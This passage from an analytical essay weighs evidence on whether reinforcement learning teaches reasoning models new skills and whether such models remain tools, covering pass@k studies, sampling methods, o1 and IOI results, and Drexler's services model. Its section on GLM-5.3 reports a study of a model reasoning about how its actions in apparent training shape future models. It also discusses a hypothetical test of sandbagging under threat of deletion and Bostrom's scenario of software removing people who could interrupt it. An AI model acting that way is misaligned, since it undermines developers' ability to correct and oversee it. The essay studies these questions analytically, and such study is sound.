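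Most of the gain in pass@1 on new problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 fell by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only about 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4.

The loss at large k is less consistent than the lack of a gain. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and three of them left pass@256 on the new problems very slightly above the base model's 69.1. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six ended slightly above the base model. The more dependable finding is that pass@256 hardly moved while pass@1 more than doubled.

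The two models also solved mostly the same problems. On AIME 2024, one trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and its base model solved those 19 and four more. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's score over hundreds of attempts, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On the grade-school set, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. The AIME check covered only six or seven problems per model, but most of those also had a sound solution. Guessing is even less likely to explain correct answers in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

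Developers have since adopted the measure. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports using pass@k with many samples to evaluate base models on hard problems, because base models' results vary a lot from sample to sample and often contain formatting errors.

### Why unsolved problems tend to stay unsolved

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out how often a problem provides any signal. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

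1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

With eight attempts, this is 99 per cent when p is 50 per cent, 8 per cent when p is 1 per cent, and 0.8 per cent when p is 0.1 per cent. The model therefore learns least often from the problems that would most extend its range.

Yue and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier training is a further cause. That training lets the model produce sensible answers, but it also restricts what the model tries, since answers far from its typical output are usually nonsense and earn no reward. Consistent with this, *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a proof that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already gives the desired answers a reasonable probability.

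A lack of training signal explains why a model doesn't learn to solve new problems, but not why it stops solving some that it could solve before. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes this loss to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, at least one of 256 attempts will almost certainly succeed, so further training on that problem cannot noticeably raise its pass@256. The training does make the model use its most common kinds of solution more often, and the rarer kinds it loses may have occasionally solved harder problems.

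Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, the average share of problems it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable after ordinary training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell. Some of these changes are due to chance. A model with a 0.2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time, and could then solve it in a second batch of attempts without any training.

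Chen and colleagues' next experiment is better evidence. They trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, because it subtracts the group's average reward from each one, which leaves zero. Their method gives each failure a reward of −1 and doesn't subtract the average, so training makes the failed attempts less probable and alternatives more probable. The inability to learn from failed groups therefore comes partly from GRPO's formula and is not a limit on reinforcement learning in general. But the gains were small. The method they built on this idea solved three more of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 at k = 256 and stayed within half a point of the base model on three other benchmarks.

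### Habits that training can strengthen

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already does, then models with different habits should gain different amounts from the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, 2025) tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They gave identical training to two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both began with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama only 30.

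The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. To test whether the habits caused the difference, they fine-tuned Llama on Countdown examples that showed these habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. This time, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen.

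Llama improved just as much when the examples showed the right habits but reached wrong final answers, so it had not simply picked up correct solutions. It stayed at about 30 to 35 per cent when the chains of thought in the examples were empty or full of placeholder text, so extra length alone did not help. In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama on mathematical web text they had selected and rewritten to contain more of these habits, and it again improved about as much as Qwen.

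When the Countdown examples displayed all four habits, reinforcement learning increased checking and backtracking but reduced the other two. Late in its own training, Qwen stopped commenting on its failed attempts and tried one combination after another. The base model supplied the methods, and reward determined which ones it kept using. The experiments used small models and one kind of puzzle, so different habits may be useful for larger models or other tasks.

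### Getting the gain by sampling

A stronger challenge to Gwern's learning claim would be a fixed procedure that got the same results from the base model without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes a procedure that comes close. It draws whole answers in proportion to their base-model probability raised to a power α. With α = 4, an answer twice as probable as another under the base model becomes sixteen times as likely to be drawn.

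Users can already make a model less random by lowering its "temperature", but this sharpens the choice of each token separately, which has a different effect from sharpening whole answers. Suppose that starting with A leads to one possible answer, with probability 0.4, and starting with B leads to three, with probability 0.2 each. The model starts with B with probability 0.6, and a lower temperature raises that probability. Sharpening whole answers with α = 2 squares the probability of each answer, so A's answer has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, while B's three have a total of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, and A becomes the more likely start. Sharpening whole answers therefore favours first steps that lead to at least one very probable answer.

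Calculating the weights exactly would require listing every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate them with a program. It generates a draft, picks a random point, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the change based on the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

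| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Model trained with GRPO on MATH | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH500, power sampling achieved 87 per cent of the gain from training. It also outperformed the trained model on programming, which the training had not covered. Lowering the temperature alone achieved two-thirds of the MATH500 gain with no extra computation, so much of the apparent benefit of training may have come from choosing tokens less randomly.

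Power sampling needs no training, but it uses about nine times as many tokens per answer. The trained model in this experiment was also a poor example of self-directed reasoning, since its answers averaged only 671 tokens, compared with the base model's 600.

On harder problems that need longer answers, the method did much worse. Zhang and colleagues applied it to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model, which then scored 9.6 per cent on AIME 2024 and 13.8 per cent on AIME 2025. The reinforcement-trained version scored about 23 per cent on both. Taking the base model's most probable token every time gave 16.7 and 13.3 per cent, so the method had no consistent benefit over this simpler approach. On MATH500, the method recovered only about 18 to 27 per cent of the gain from training, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues' baseline already used a fairly low temperature, which probably explains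 part of the difference from Karan and Du's result.

### Evidence that training can extend a model's range

Yue and colleagues describe experiments that were short by the standards of commercial training, and they suggest that longer training or repeated interaction with an environment might change the result. Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025) as evidence that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

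Higher accuracy after long training does not by itself show that a model has gained new abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that 2,000 more training steps, after progress had apparently stopped, raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent under marking that was lenient about format. But the paper also examines 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and the base model solved every one within 64 attempts.

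Cai and colleagues tried to extend the range. They had each model attempt every training problem 256 times to find the problems it rarely or never solved. In each round, a teacher model wrote worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those solutions before applying ordinary GRPO. Across five models, three rounds raised average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

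Chance is unlikely to explain this result. The five starting models had failed on 538 problems in total, counting each model's failures separately. After training, the models could solve 226 of these and had lost the ability to solve only 38 others, whereas random variation alone would produce about as many losses as gains. A measurement problem is harder to rule out. One of the starting models had already been trained to reason, yet its pass@1 on AIME 2024 was zero. A score that low suggests that many answers were cut off or were unreadable to the marking program, so some of the improvement may come from finishing answers in the expected form.

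The new methods also came from the teacher. This agrees with another finding by Yue and colleagues, that a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's answers beat its base model at every value of k. In both cases the model learned from imitation to produce solutions that it had not been finding for itself.

Better evidence of discovery comes from tasks that combine simpler skills. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models first learned component skills by imitation, then practised combining them through reinforcement learning. They stayed ahead of models trained only by imitation, even with 512 attempts per problem. When the imitation stage had already included combined problems, the advantage disappeared by 32 attempts. Park, Kaur and Arora found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) that models trained on Countdown could solve puzzles with more numbers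 than they had practised on, using forms of expression absent from their training.

These results may depend on the task. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that could solve individual algebra problems did not learn from reinforcement learning to chain them together unless their earlier training examples had included some short chains.

### What the mathematical proofs add

The AI systems that proved long-open theorems in 2026 could not have copied the proofs from human text, but this does not establish that reinforcement learning created their ability to find them. A base model might already have had a tiny chance of finding such a proof. Even a tiny chance is useful when a program can check proofs, because developers can run many attempts and keep the one that passes.

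That explanation is less plausible for long proofs. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps, and a model chooses the right step 90 per cent of the time but cannot recover from a mistake. Its chance of finishing is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. If training raises the rate to 99 per cent per step, the chance becomes about 13 per cent. Every step in the proof is one the base model would often have chosen, yet training turns a practically impossible proof into one that takes several attempts. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts, so saying that the base model could already produce a proof means little without a limit on that number. To find out how much reinforcement learning contributed to the proofs, someone would have to give the base model the same tools, checker and computation.

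### Whether control is learned or only selected

If training only makes existing habits more or less frequent, it arguably selects a way of controlling computation rather than teaching one. The reply is that choosing reliably among available moves is what a policy does. A chess master has the same legal moves as a beginner and wins by choosing better ones. Similarly, a model can learn when to check its work even if it could already check it before training.

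Zhang and colleagues offer some of the best evidence for this reply in the experiment that used the trained model's choice for about 4 per cent of tokens. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35 per cent of the gain from training. Also using the trained model's choices at later points added 5.2 percentage points to the score, while using the base model's own most likely token at those points added only 1.5. The base model's uncertainty was already a good guide to where the important choices lay, so the harder part was choosing the right token there.

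Not all of those choices concerned the control of computation. In successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and words such as "Alright" and "Wait" made up only about 2 per cent. Some of the wording may have redirected the reasoning, but some may reflect better mathematics or a different style. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that operate a computer through typed commands. It tracked 60 skills, and those that were rare before reinforcement learning mostly stayed rare afterwards. Its interpretation is that training mainly changed how the models selected and combined skills they already had.

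The large-k results also do not refute the capability claim, because a user who asks once does not get pass@256 performance. That requires generating 256 answers and recognising a correct one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, training gave a real but modest advantage. The 4-billion-parameter base model needed four attempts at an AIME problem to match the trained model's success rate of about 20 per cent on one attempt. The trained model's answers were twice as long, so the base model used about twice as many tokens in total, and it also needed a perfect judge to pick out the correct answer.

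The evidence for the learning claim is more mixed. The pass@k results fit Gwern's view that reinforcement learning is better for learning control than for learning something complex from scratch, but they fit Gwern's argument about exploration less well. AlphaGo improved by finding strong moves that its human examples had not taught it. The language models in these experiments rarely learned to solve problems they had never solved before, unless a teacher first showed them how or the researchers changed how training treats failure.

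## The case that a reasoning model is still a tool

Even if better control over computation explained all the gains from reasoning training, Karnofsky could still call the resulting model a tool, because the 2012 debate was about who decides what happens in the world. When a model controls how it works through a question but only outputs an answer, a person still decides whether to act on that answer.

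### Karnofsky's test

Karnofsky's definitions separate calculating the best action from carrying it out. R1 writes its reasoning, a closing tag, and then an answer, which ordinary software displays. However often the model checks its reasoning, the developers still choose whether the software displays the answer or executes it, so the two steps are as easy to separate as they were in Google Maps.

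In a passage that Gwern quotes, Karnofsky also calls it "a category error" to describe such a program as wanting something. His reason is that the program finds the action that would score highest and then describes it, and neither step is an instruction to maximise a parameter. Reinforcement learning does aim to maximise a reward, but only during training. When a customer asks R1 a question, no program marks the answer, and the model's adjustable numbers do not change. Drexler (2019) argues more generally, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, that a reward is a signal for adjusting a system, not something the system pursues, and that reinforcement learning need not produce agents.

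Reasoning models fit Karnofsky's second step less well. A reasoning model usually gives one answer without the next-best options, and o1's users saw only a summary of its reasoning. Even the full chain of thought may mislead, because it can be a plausible story that does not match the computation behind the answer, according to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026). The user still decides what to do, but with less information than a driver who compares three routes on a map.

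Some of Gwern's wording supports Karnofsky here. The essay's summary describes tools as AIs "limited to pure computation", which fits a model that reasons and replies. Gwern's superset proof turns an agent into a tool by having it take no actions "besides communication or random choice", and a model that only replies meets that condition. The list of internal actions supports the opposite view, but there Gwern describes "agentiness" as something any tool would benefit from having. A reader could therefore accept the whole list and still conclude that reasoning models are tools with some agentiness.

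Karnofsky's test also classifies the whole system a model is used in, so the same model can be a tool in one product and part of an agent in another. One forum contributor pointed out that a calculator is a tool, but a larger system that uses the calculator to pursue some goal is not. How much the user decides matters too. Gwern warns that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them, and a user who carries out every answer without reading it decides very little.

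### Services in place of one agent

Drexler bases an alternative to the single superintelligent agent on how people make and use AI systems. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a January 2019 workshop, Drexler (2019) says that AI systems come from research and development and that they perform tasks, or provide services. Research and development itself consists of tasks, so AI can gradually automate it. The result would be a growing range of services, including the service of developing new ones. Drexler calls the end point comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, and adds that "the 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI", meaning that the whole collection of services is general and no single system has to be.

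The philosopher Nick Bostrom had objected to this kind of plan in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage that Gwern quotes, Bostrom argues that ordinary software could not replace general intelligence, because the economy contains too many tasks and some would change before anyone had written programs for them all. Drexler answers that writing the programs is one of the tasks to automate. Bostrom also saw enormous value in automating software development, but took it as a reason to expect a general intelligence that could improve itself. Bostrom and Drexler disagree about whether the ability to acquire new skills has to belong to a single system with its own goals.

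Drexler's model includes agents. In the report's abstract, he calls them "a class of service-providing products" and denies that they are a natural or necessary engine of progress. A delivery robot, for example, could be both an agent and a service. But Drexler denies that a general agent would offer compelling value beyond what a set of services could provide. Gwern's one-line summary, that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency, is therefore a little too simple.

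A service can also be intelligent. *Book Review* gives the example of a superintelligent Google Translate that handles complicated puns across several languages and captures subtleties that native speakers miss, but is still only a translation app. If it spent ten minutes on one difficult pun, it would be doing the same job more carefully.

Drexler goes further and argues that strong optimisation can narrow what a system does. This sounds odd if one imagines an optimiser as something that always wants more. But if the objective is bounded, and it counts resources as a cost, then using more of them than the task deserves is a failure to optimise. Let V be the value of a right answer, p(n) the probability of being right after n tokens of reasoning, and c the cost of a token. The objective is

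V p(n) − c n,

and the best place to stop is where V p′(n) = c, the point at which one more token costs as much as it is expected to gain. Suppose, to invent some figures, that p(n) = 1 − e^(−n/2000), a right answer is worth $1, and a million tokens cost $10. The best length is then about 7,800 tokens, at which point the model is right 98 per cent of the time. A model that went on to 50,000 tokens would spend another 42 cents to gain 2 cents' worth of accuracy. Training it harder on this objective would make it stop sooner.

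R1-Zero fits this picture only in part, since its tasks were bounded but its reward left out the cost c.

### Whether services would win economically

Drexler also disputes the economic half of Gwern's essay. He distinguishes tactical tasks from strategic decisions and argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand the strategic decisions to AI systems. He also says effective human oversight of design work adds value rather than being an obstacle.

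By Amdahl's law, the time a firm saves by dropping an occasional human decision depends on how much of the total time that decision takes. The share is small at present speeds, which supports Drexler's view of the incentives, but it would grow as machines got faster. Drexler's case would then depend on human judgement being worth more than the time it takes. That may well be true for choosing a company's strategy, but it is much less likely for approving each trade.

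A reader of Drexler's work raised another objection, that even if services could do everything the productive economy needs, an agent that can be told to make money with little or no supervision would be very valuable to its owner. This is a good objection because markets supply what individuals find worth buying, including things that add nothing to society's wealth.

Drexler reviewed the model four years after publishing it and thought it still fitted reality quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but one general language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that general capabilities can support focused roles. But he conceded that language models had significantly weakened, though not destroyed, his argument that a general agent would be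 more complex than a set of services. He also thought people would probably develop such agents, even though services had made them less valuable.

Drexler's economic forecast is therefore less confident than it was in 2019, but his view of what AI systems are has changed less. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) traces people's intuitions about intelligence to their having known only intelligences that came from biological evolution. Unlike an organism, which has to act on its surroundings to survive, an AI system can be useful without acting on its surroundings or persisting. For example, a model can reason about one question, answer it and keep nothing afterwards.

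### Freedom to compute and freedom to act

In an online forum, a commenter who had worked in high-frequency trading mostly agreed with Gwern's essay that AIs limited to giving advice would be too restricted, and expected their autonomy to increase smoothly as they proved capable. But the commenter saw a wide gap between giving advice and full autonomy, and another between full autonomy and optimising the whole world for some goal. On this view, choosing training examples or tuning a network's settings is very far from full autonomy. The commenter did not think the essay made very strong claims, since one could accept that AIs will take many actions and still expect people to constrain which ones.

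Trading is Gwern's own example of an industry that cannot wait for human approval. The commenter described trading programs as among the most autonomous AIs then in use, though not very sophisticated and tightly constrained in what they could do. Such a program is an agent by Karnofsky's definition because it buys and sells without asking, even if it follows the same short calculation every time. A reasoning model that spends twenty minutes choosing between proof strategies is a tool by the same definition. Since a system can have either kind of freedom without the other, evidence of one is weak evidence of the other.

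Someone replied that trading may be a special case because narrow programs can automate all of it, and that people might be unable to specify the constraints well in more complicated work, such as management. This is a serious reason to doubt how long the middle ground will last, but it concerns what people will let AI systems do, not whether deliberation is itself a form of agency.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* offers a more detailed way to locate a system in this middle ground, based on which control functions belong to the learned model and which belong to people or the surrounding software. These functions include setting goals, granting permissions, storing memories, deciding when to stop, recovering from errors and verifying results. In a reasoning model that only answers questions, training has strengthened the model's part in the last three. The user still sets the goal, and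 the surrounding software still controls permissions and any memory between conversations. The paper places Drexler's services at one end of its range, with most control outside the model, and integrated agents at the other. It also notes that the training method doesn't determine where a system belongs, since a model trained by reinforcement learning can still work inside software that controls these functions.

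### Bostrom's self-managing software

Bostrom thought the boundary was less secure. In another passage of *Superintelligence* that Gwern quotes, a programmer specifies what counts as success and leaves the software to search for a solution. If its methods are sophisticated enough, the software may also manage the search, for instance by planning which areas to explore first, what data to gather, and how best to use the available computing power. Then, Bostrom writes, the machine "may begin to seem less like a mere tool and more like an agent."

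Bostrom's description fits a reasoning model remarkably well, although his book was published ten years before o1. His software, however, keeps searching until a solution meets the programmer's criterion. A reasoning model usually has no such criterion when it answers a customer, so it has to determine when to stop, which gives it more discretion than Bostrom's software had.

Bostrom's next step is harder to apply. He suggests that the software might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computing resources and removing people who could interrupt it. But software that can allocate the resources a programmer has provided can acquire new ones only if its available actions include some way of getting them. A model whose only output is an answer can recommend buying more processors, but a person then decides whether to buy them. Bostrom's passage explains how good search could produce plans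 that call for outside action, but it does not show that managing a search already amounts to such action.

Bostrom concludes that powerful tools may behave like agents without anyone intending it, and that programmers might do better to build an agent deliberately, because they could then see more easily which criteria determine its output. Gwern reverses the argument, reasoning that if software makes agent-like plans only once it is sufficiently capable, anyone who wants a tool that capable has to build software that can make such plans. This gives more reason to expect that a first-rate tool will plan this way, but it leaves open whether the planning ever serves any purpose other than answering the question the tool was given.

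### Defining "tool-like"

Much of this disagreement persists because neither side has said how to measure whether a system is a tool. One participant in the forum debates thought that almost the whole disagreement depended on finding a measurable definition of "tool-like", which would take substantial scientific progress, and compared the problem to defining the line between living and non-living matter. Another replied that people who can't say what an agent would look like can't update on evidence about agents either. This second participant suggested betting on the outcome and letting others judge it, or asking AI researchers to rate how much a system seems to want things. Such a poll would be easy to run, but it would measure impressions, and people's impressions of even Google Maps depend on whether they count the company behind it as part of the system.

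A third participant defined a tool-like system as one with no unconditional preferences about the outside world, meaning none that it holds regardless of its task. Its output depends on the task, as a calculator's depends on the sum. The participant thought that most base models came close to meeting this definition, but that systems trained by reinforcement learning on sparse, distant rewards did not.

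The definition and the rule of thumb can classify R1-Zero differently. The rule of thumb excludes it from being tool-like because it received its reward only after thousands of tokens. But the reward was for answering the question correctly, which is conditional on the question and requires no particular state of the outside world. R1-Zero could therefore still meet the definition, unless training also gave it some broader preference as a side effect, which can only be determined by testing the trained model.

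Gwern's footnote on the price of computation suggests two tests. An experimenter can keep the question the same and vary the price of computing, then vary the value of a right answer. In the invented example above, doubling the price of tokens should shorten the reasoning from about 7,800 tokens to 6,400, and raising the value of the answer from $1 to $10 should lengthen it to 12,400. A model that responds in roughly this way is weighing effort against results. One that always writes the same amount, or writes more only because a question looks difficult, controls its effort more crudely.

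These tests measure agency over computation. They cannot show that a system is an agent in Karnofsky's sense, because a programmer could write the formula into a route planner, which would pass both tests and remain a tool. What Karnofsky and Bostrom disagree about is whether a system pursues ends beyond the present answer, so a third test is needed. One way to run it is to ask the same question q under two descriptions, w₁ and w₂, of what will happen after the answer, where neither description affects which answer is right. For a tool,

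P(a | q, w₁) = P(a | q, w₂)

for every possible answer a. For example, an experimenter could set the same algebra problem twice, and tell the model once that developers will train its successor on the answer and once that they will delete it. If the model solves the problem under one description and deliberately fails under the other, it is pursuing something besides the solution. The experimenter would also need to add irrelevant sentences as a control, because, as *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out, superficial changes of wording can alter a model's behaviour even when the task is the same.

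### GLM-5.3 and ends beyond the answer

The most relevant evidence for the third test comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports observations from transcripts of standard behavioural evaluations of GLM-5.3, a language model from China. The model sometimes considered that developers might use its outputs for further training, so that whatever it did now could become more common in later models. Sometimes it reasoned that this training could reinforce a bad action. Sometimes it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations, and took this into account when deciding what to do in what it believed was training.

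Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. They had not tried to elicit it, and it appeared in settings that did not mention training or future models. A calculator does nothing like this. Drexler's services have objectives bounded in time and scope, and a system that chooses an action partly for its effect on a later model exceeds those bounds, even if a person reads every word of its output. Karnofsky's two steps could still be separated, but the calculation in the first would no longer concern only the user's question.

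Højmark and Newman say the reasoning occurs only "occasionally". They studied only the finished model, so they could not observe whether such reasoning had affected its training, and they urge others to look for it throughout training. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it assumed its developers shared, so the transcripts do not show a model with a purpose opposed to theirs. It is also unclear how much the written reasoning contributed to the behaviour. The third test would help, because it compares the model's actions without relying on its explanation of them.

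Højmark and Newman suspect that this reasoning developed from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, and from elaborate reasoning about the tests themselves. If they are right, a reward can be something a model reasons about and tries to obtain, as well as a signal for adjusting it, contrary to Drexler's claim that reinforcement learning systems do not seek rewards. Drexler's other claim, that such training need not produce agents, could still be true, because one model's occasional behaviour doesn't show what the method must produce. But we could no longer safely assume that a model trained this way has no goals of its own.

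Højmark and Newman did not test whether the model's freedom to decide how long to reason contributed to their result. A chain of thought lets a model consider its future training, but a chain of fixed length would do so too. The finding therefore counts against treating every reasoning model as a pure tool, but it does not show that control over computation makes a model less of a tool.

### Which claims the tool view accepts

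Someone who holds that reasoning models are tools can accept the capability claim in full. Karnofsky set no limit on how well a tool may calculate, and Drexler expected services to reach superintelligent levels. They can also accept the learning claim, since Drexler describes end-to-end reinforcement learning as compatible with the services model.

The market claim can mean two things. One is that buyers prefer models that direct their own reasoning, as they would if those models were simply better tools. Gwern makes the larger claim that buyers want agents because they want results rather than advice. Drexler disputes this in his forecast, and sales of a model that only answers questions cannot show which of them is right.

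The sharpest disagreement is over the expansion claim. On the tool view, a model's control over its reasoning is not by itself a reason to expect it to gain control over anything else. If such models do start to act in the world, it will be because people connected them to it for their own reasons, and the same model without those connections will still be a tool.

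## Does self-directed reasoning beat fixed rules at equal cost?

People who regard reasoning models as tools can still accept the capability claim, so experiments are needed to settle whether self-directed reasoning beats a fixed rule with the same resources. Ord's data on the Claude models were not enough to test this, because they did not include the base model's score with thirty times as many tokens.

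### OpenAI's scores for o1

When OpenAI announced o1, it published scores for single answers and for majority votes over 64 answers, in per cent.

| Model | AIME 2024, one answer | AIME 2024, vote of 64 | GPQA Diamond, one answer | GPQA Diamond, vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | 50.6 | 56.1 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 56.7 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 78.0 |

The announcement's text gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12 per cent, or 1.8 problems out of 15, but the table gives 9.3. Either way, a single answer from o1 did far better than 64 answers from GPT-4o.

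Voting probably helped GPT-4o so little because its most common answer was often wrong. If a model gives the right answer to a question 30 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, adding more votes only makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

OpenAI did not publish the number of tokens behind these scores. If GPT-4o's answers averaged 500 tokens, 64 of them would total 32,000, more than three times R1's average on competition problems. A single answer from o1 may therefore have used fewer tokens than the vote it beat. This comparison is suggestive but not controlled. OpenAI ran o1 at its highest test-time setting and did not disclose its base model, and o1's training may have taught it mathematics as well as how to direct its reasoning. A plain vote is also one of the weaker fixed rules.

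Fixed rules applied outside the model still raised o1's AIME score. Voting among 64 answers raised it to 83 per cent, and picking the best of 1,000 answers with a separately trained scoring function raised it to 93 per cent. Voting gained about a third of the marks that single answers had missed, and the scoring function gained nearly three-quarters. On GPQA Diamond, voting added less than a point overall and slightly lowered o1's score on the biology questions. OpenAI gave no result for o1 spending 64 times as many tokens on one chain of thought, so we can't tell whether voting was a better use of those tokens than longer reasoning.

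### From hand-written selection to learned checking

OpenAI also entered a version of o1, called o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students that allows 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how engineers chose what o1-ioi would submit.

The engineers split each problem into its scored subtasks and sampled 10,000 programs from the model for each one. The model also wrote programs to generate random test inputs and to check that those inputs were valid. The engineers' software ran the candidates on 256 inputs and grouped those that gave the same outputs. It scored the groups using a learned function and penalties for failing the contest's public examples, with the penalties tuned on problems from earlier years. Then it submitted the best candidates in rotation,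 starting with the hardest subtask.

The system scored 213 points, whereas 50 submissions chosen at random would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection strategy, it scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore produced much better programs than those selected using the engineers' rules.

On Codeforces, a site that rates competitive programmers, o1-ioi had a rating of 1807 without selection. The full strategy raised it to 2214. One very simple rule, rejecting programs that failed the public examples, raised it to 2092 on its own, which is 70 per cent of the full gain.

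OpenAI's next model, o3, reached a rating of 2724 on Codeforces and scored 396 points on the IOI problems without the hand-written strategy. Reinforcement learning had taught it to do some of the same checking itself. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, ran both on small cases and compared the outputs. This is good evidence for Gwern's learning claim, because training produced a useful form of control that engineers had previously written by hand.

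The evidence for the capability claim is weaker. o3 had much more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, and OpenAI did not test o3 with the old selection strategy, so the improvement has several possible causes. OpenAI also still used a simple rule outside the model to choose submissions, sampling 1,024 programs per problem from o3 and submitting the 50 that had used the most test-time compute.

Later teams went back to more elaborate rules. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a system much like OpenAI's, which groups and ranks solutions and submits them in rotation. It brought the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b to gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with an outside loop that makes the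 model refine its programs over several rounds. Learned checking has replaced some of the engineers' rules, but teams that want the highest score still add rules.

### Adapting effort from outside

A program outside the model can also decide how much effort to put into each question. A month before o1 came out, Snell, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), using Google's PaLM 2-S* on competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They trained versions of the model to revise wrong answers and to score the steps of a solution. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them, and looked for the best strategy at each level.

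Easy problems tended to benefit from a series of revisions, since the first attempt was usually close. Harder ones gained more from independent attempts or a tree search, which could try different approaches. By matching the strategy to the difficulty, Snell and colleagues got results as good as those of best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one that a trained scoring model rates highest, with about a quarter of the computation. On problems that the model already solved some of the time, this method could also help it beat a model 14 times as large that used the same total computation.

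The result supports Gwern's view that adapting effort to the problem saves computation. But the researchers' program adapted the effort, much as a statistician's rule does in a medical trial, so the saving does not require a model that directs itself. The saving is also smaller than reported, because the program needed 2,048 sample answers per problem to judge the difficulty, and Snell and colleagues did not count the computation used to generate them. A model that recognises a hard problem as it works would not need those samples.

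In the January 2025 comment on o1, Gwern objected that Snell and colleagues assumed fixed models and measured average performance. In Gwern's view, the hardest problems are worth the most, and a laboratory that keeps training new models can improve the search itself instead of just doing more of it. Snell and colleagues' results partly support this, since extra computation helped very little on the hardest questions. But the objection is about what a laboratory should invest in over several years, so it doesn't settle whether a given model would do better by directing itself or by following a program.

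*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) extended the approach and found that the best strategy depends on the model, the judge and the difficulty of the problem. With the right combination, a model with 1 billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on MATH500, but someone had to find that combination first.

### Making a model think longer

Researchers can also control when a model stops reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors and involved no reinforcement learning. They then used a method they called budget forcing to control how long the new model, s1-32B, reasoned. If the model reached a token limit, their software closed its reasoning and made it answer. If the model ended its reasoning too early, the software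 removed the closing marker and added the word "Wait".

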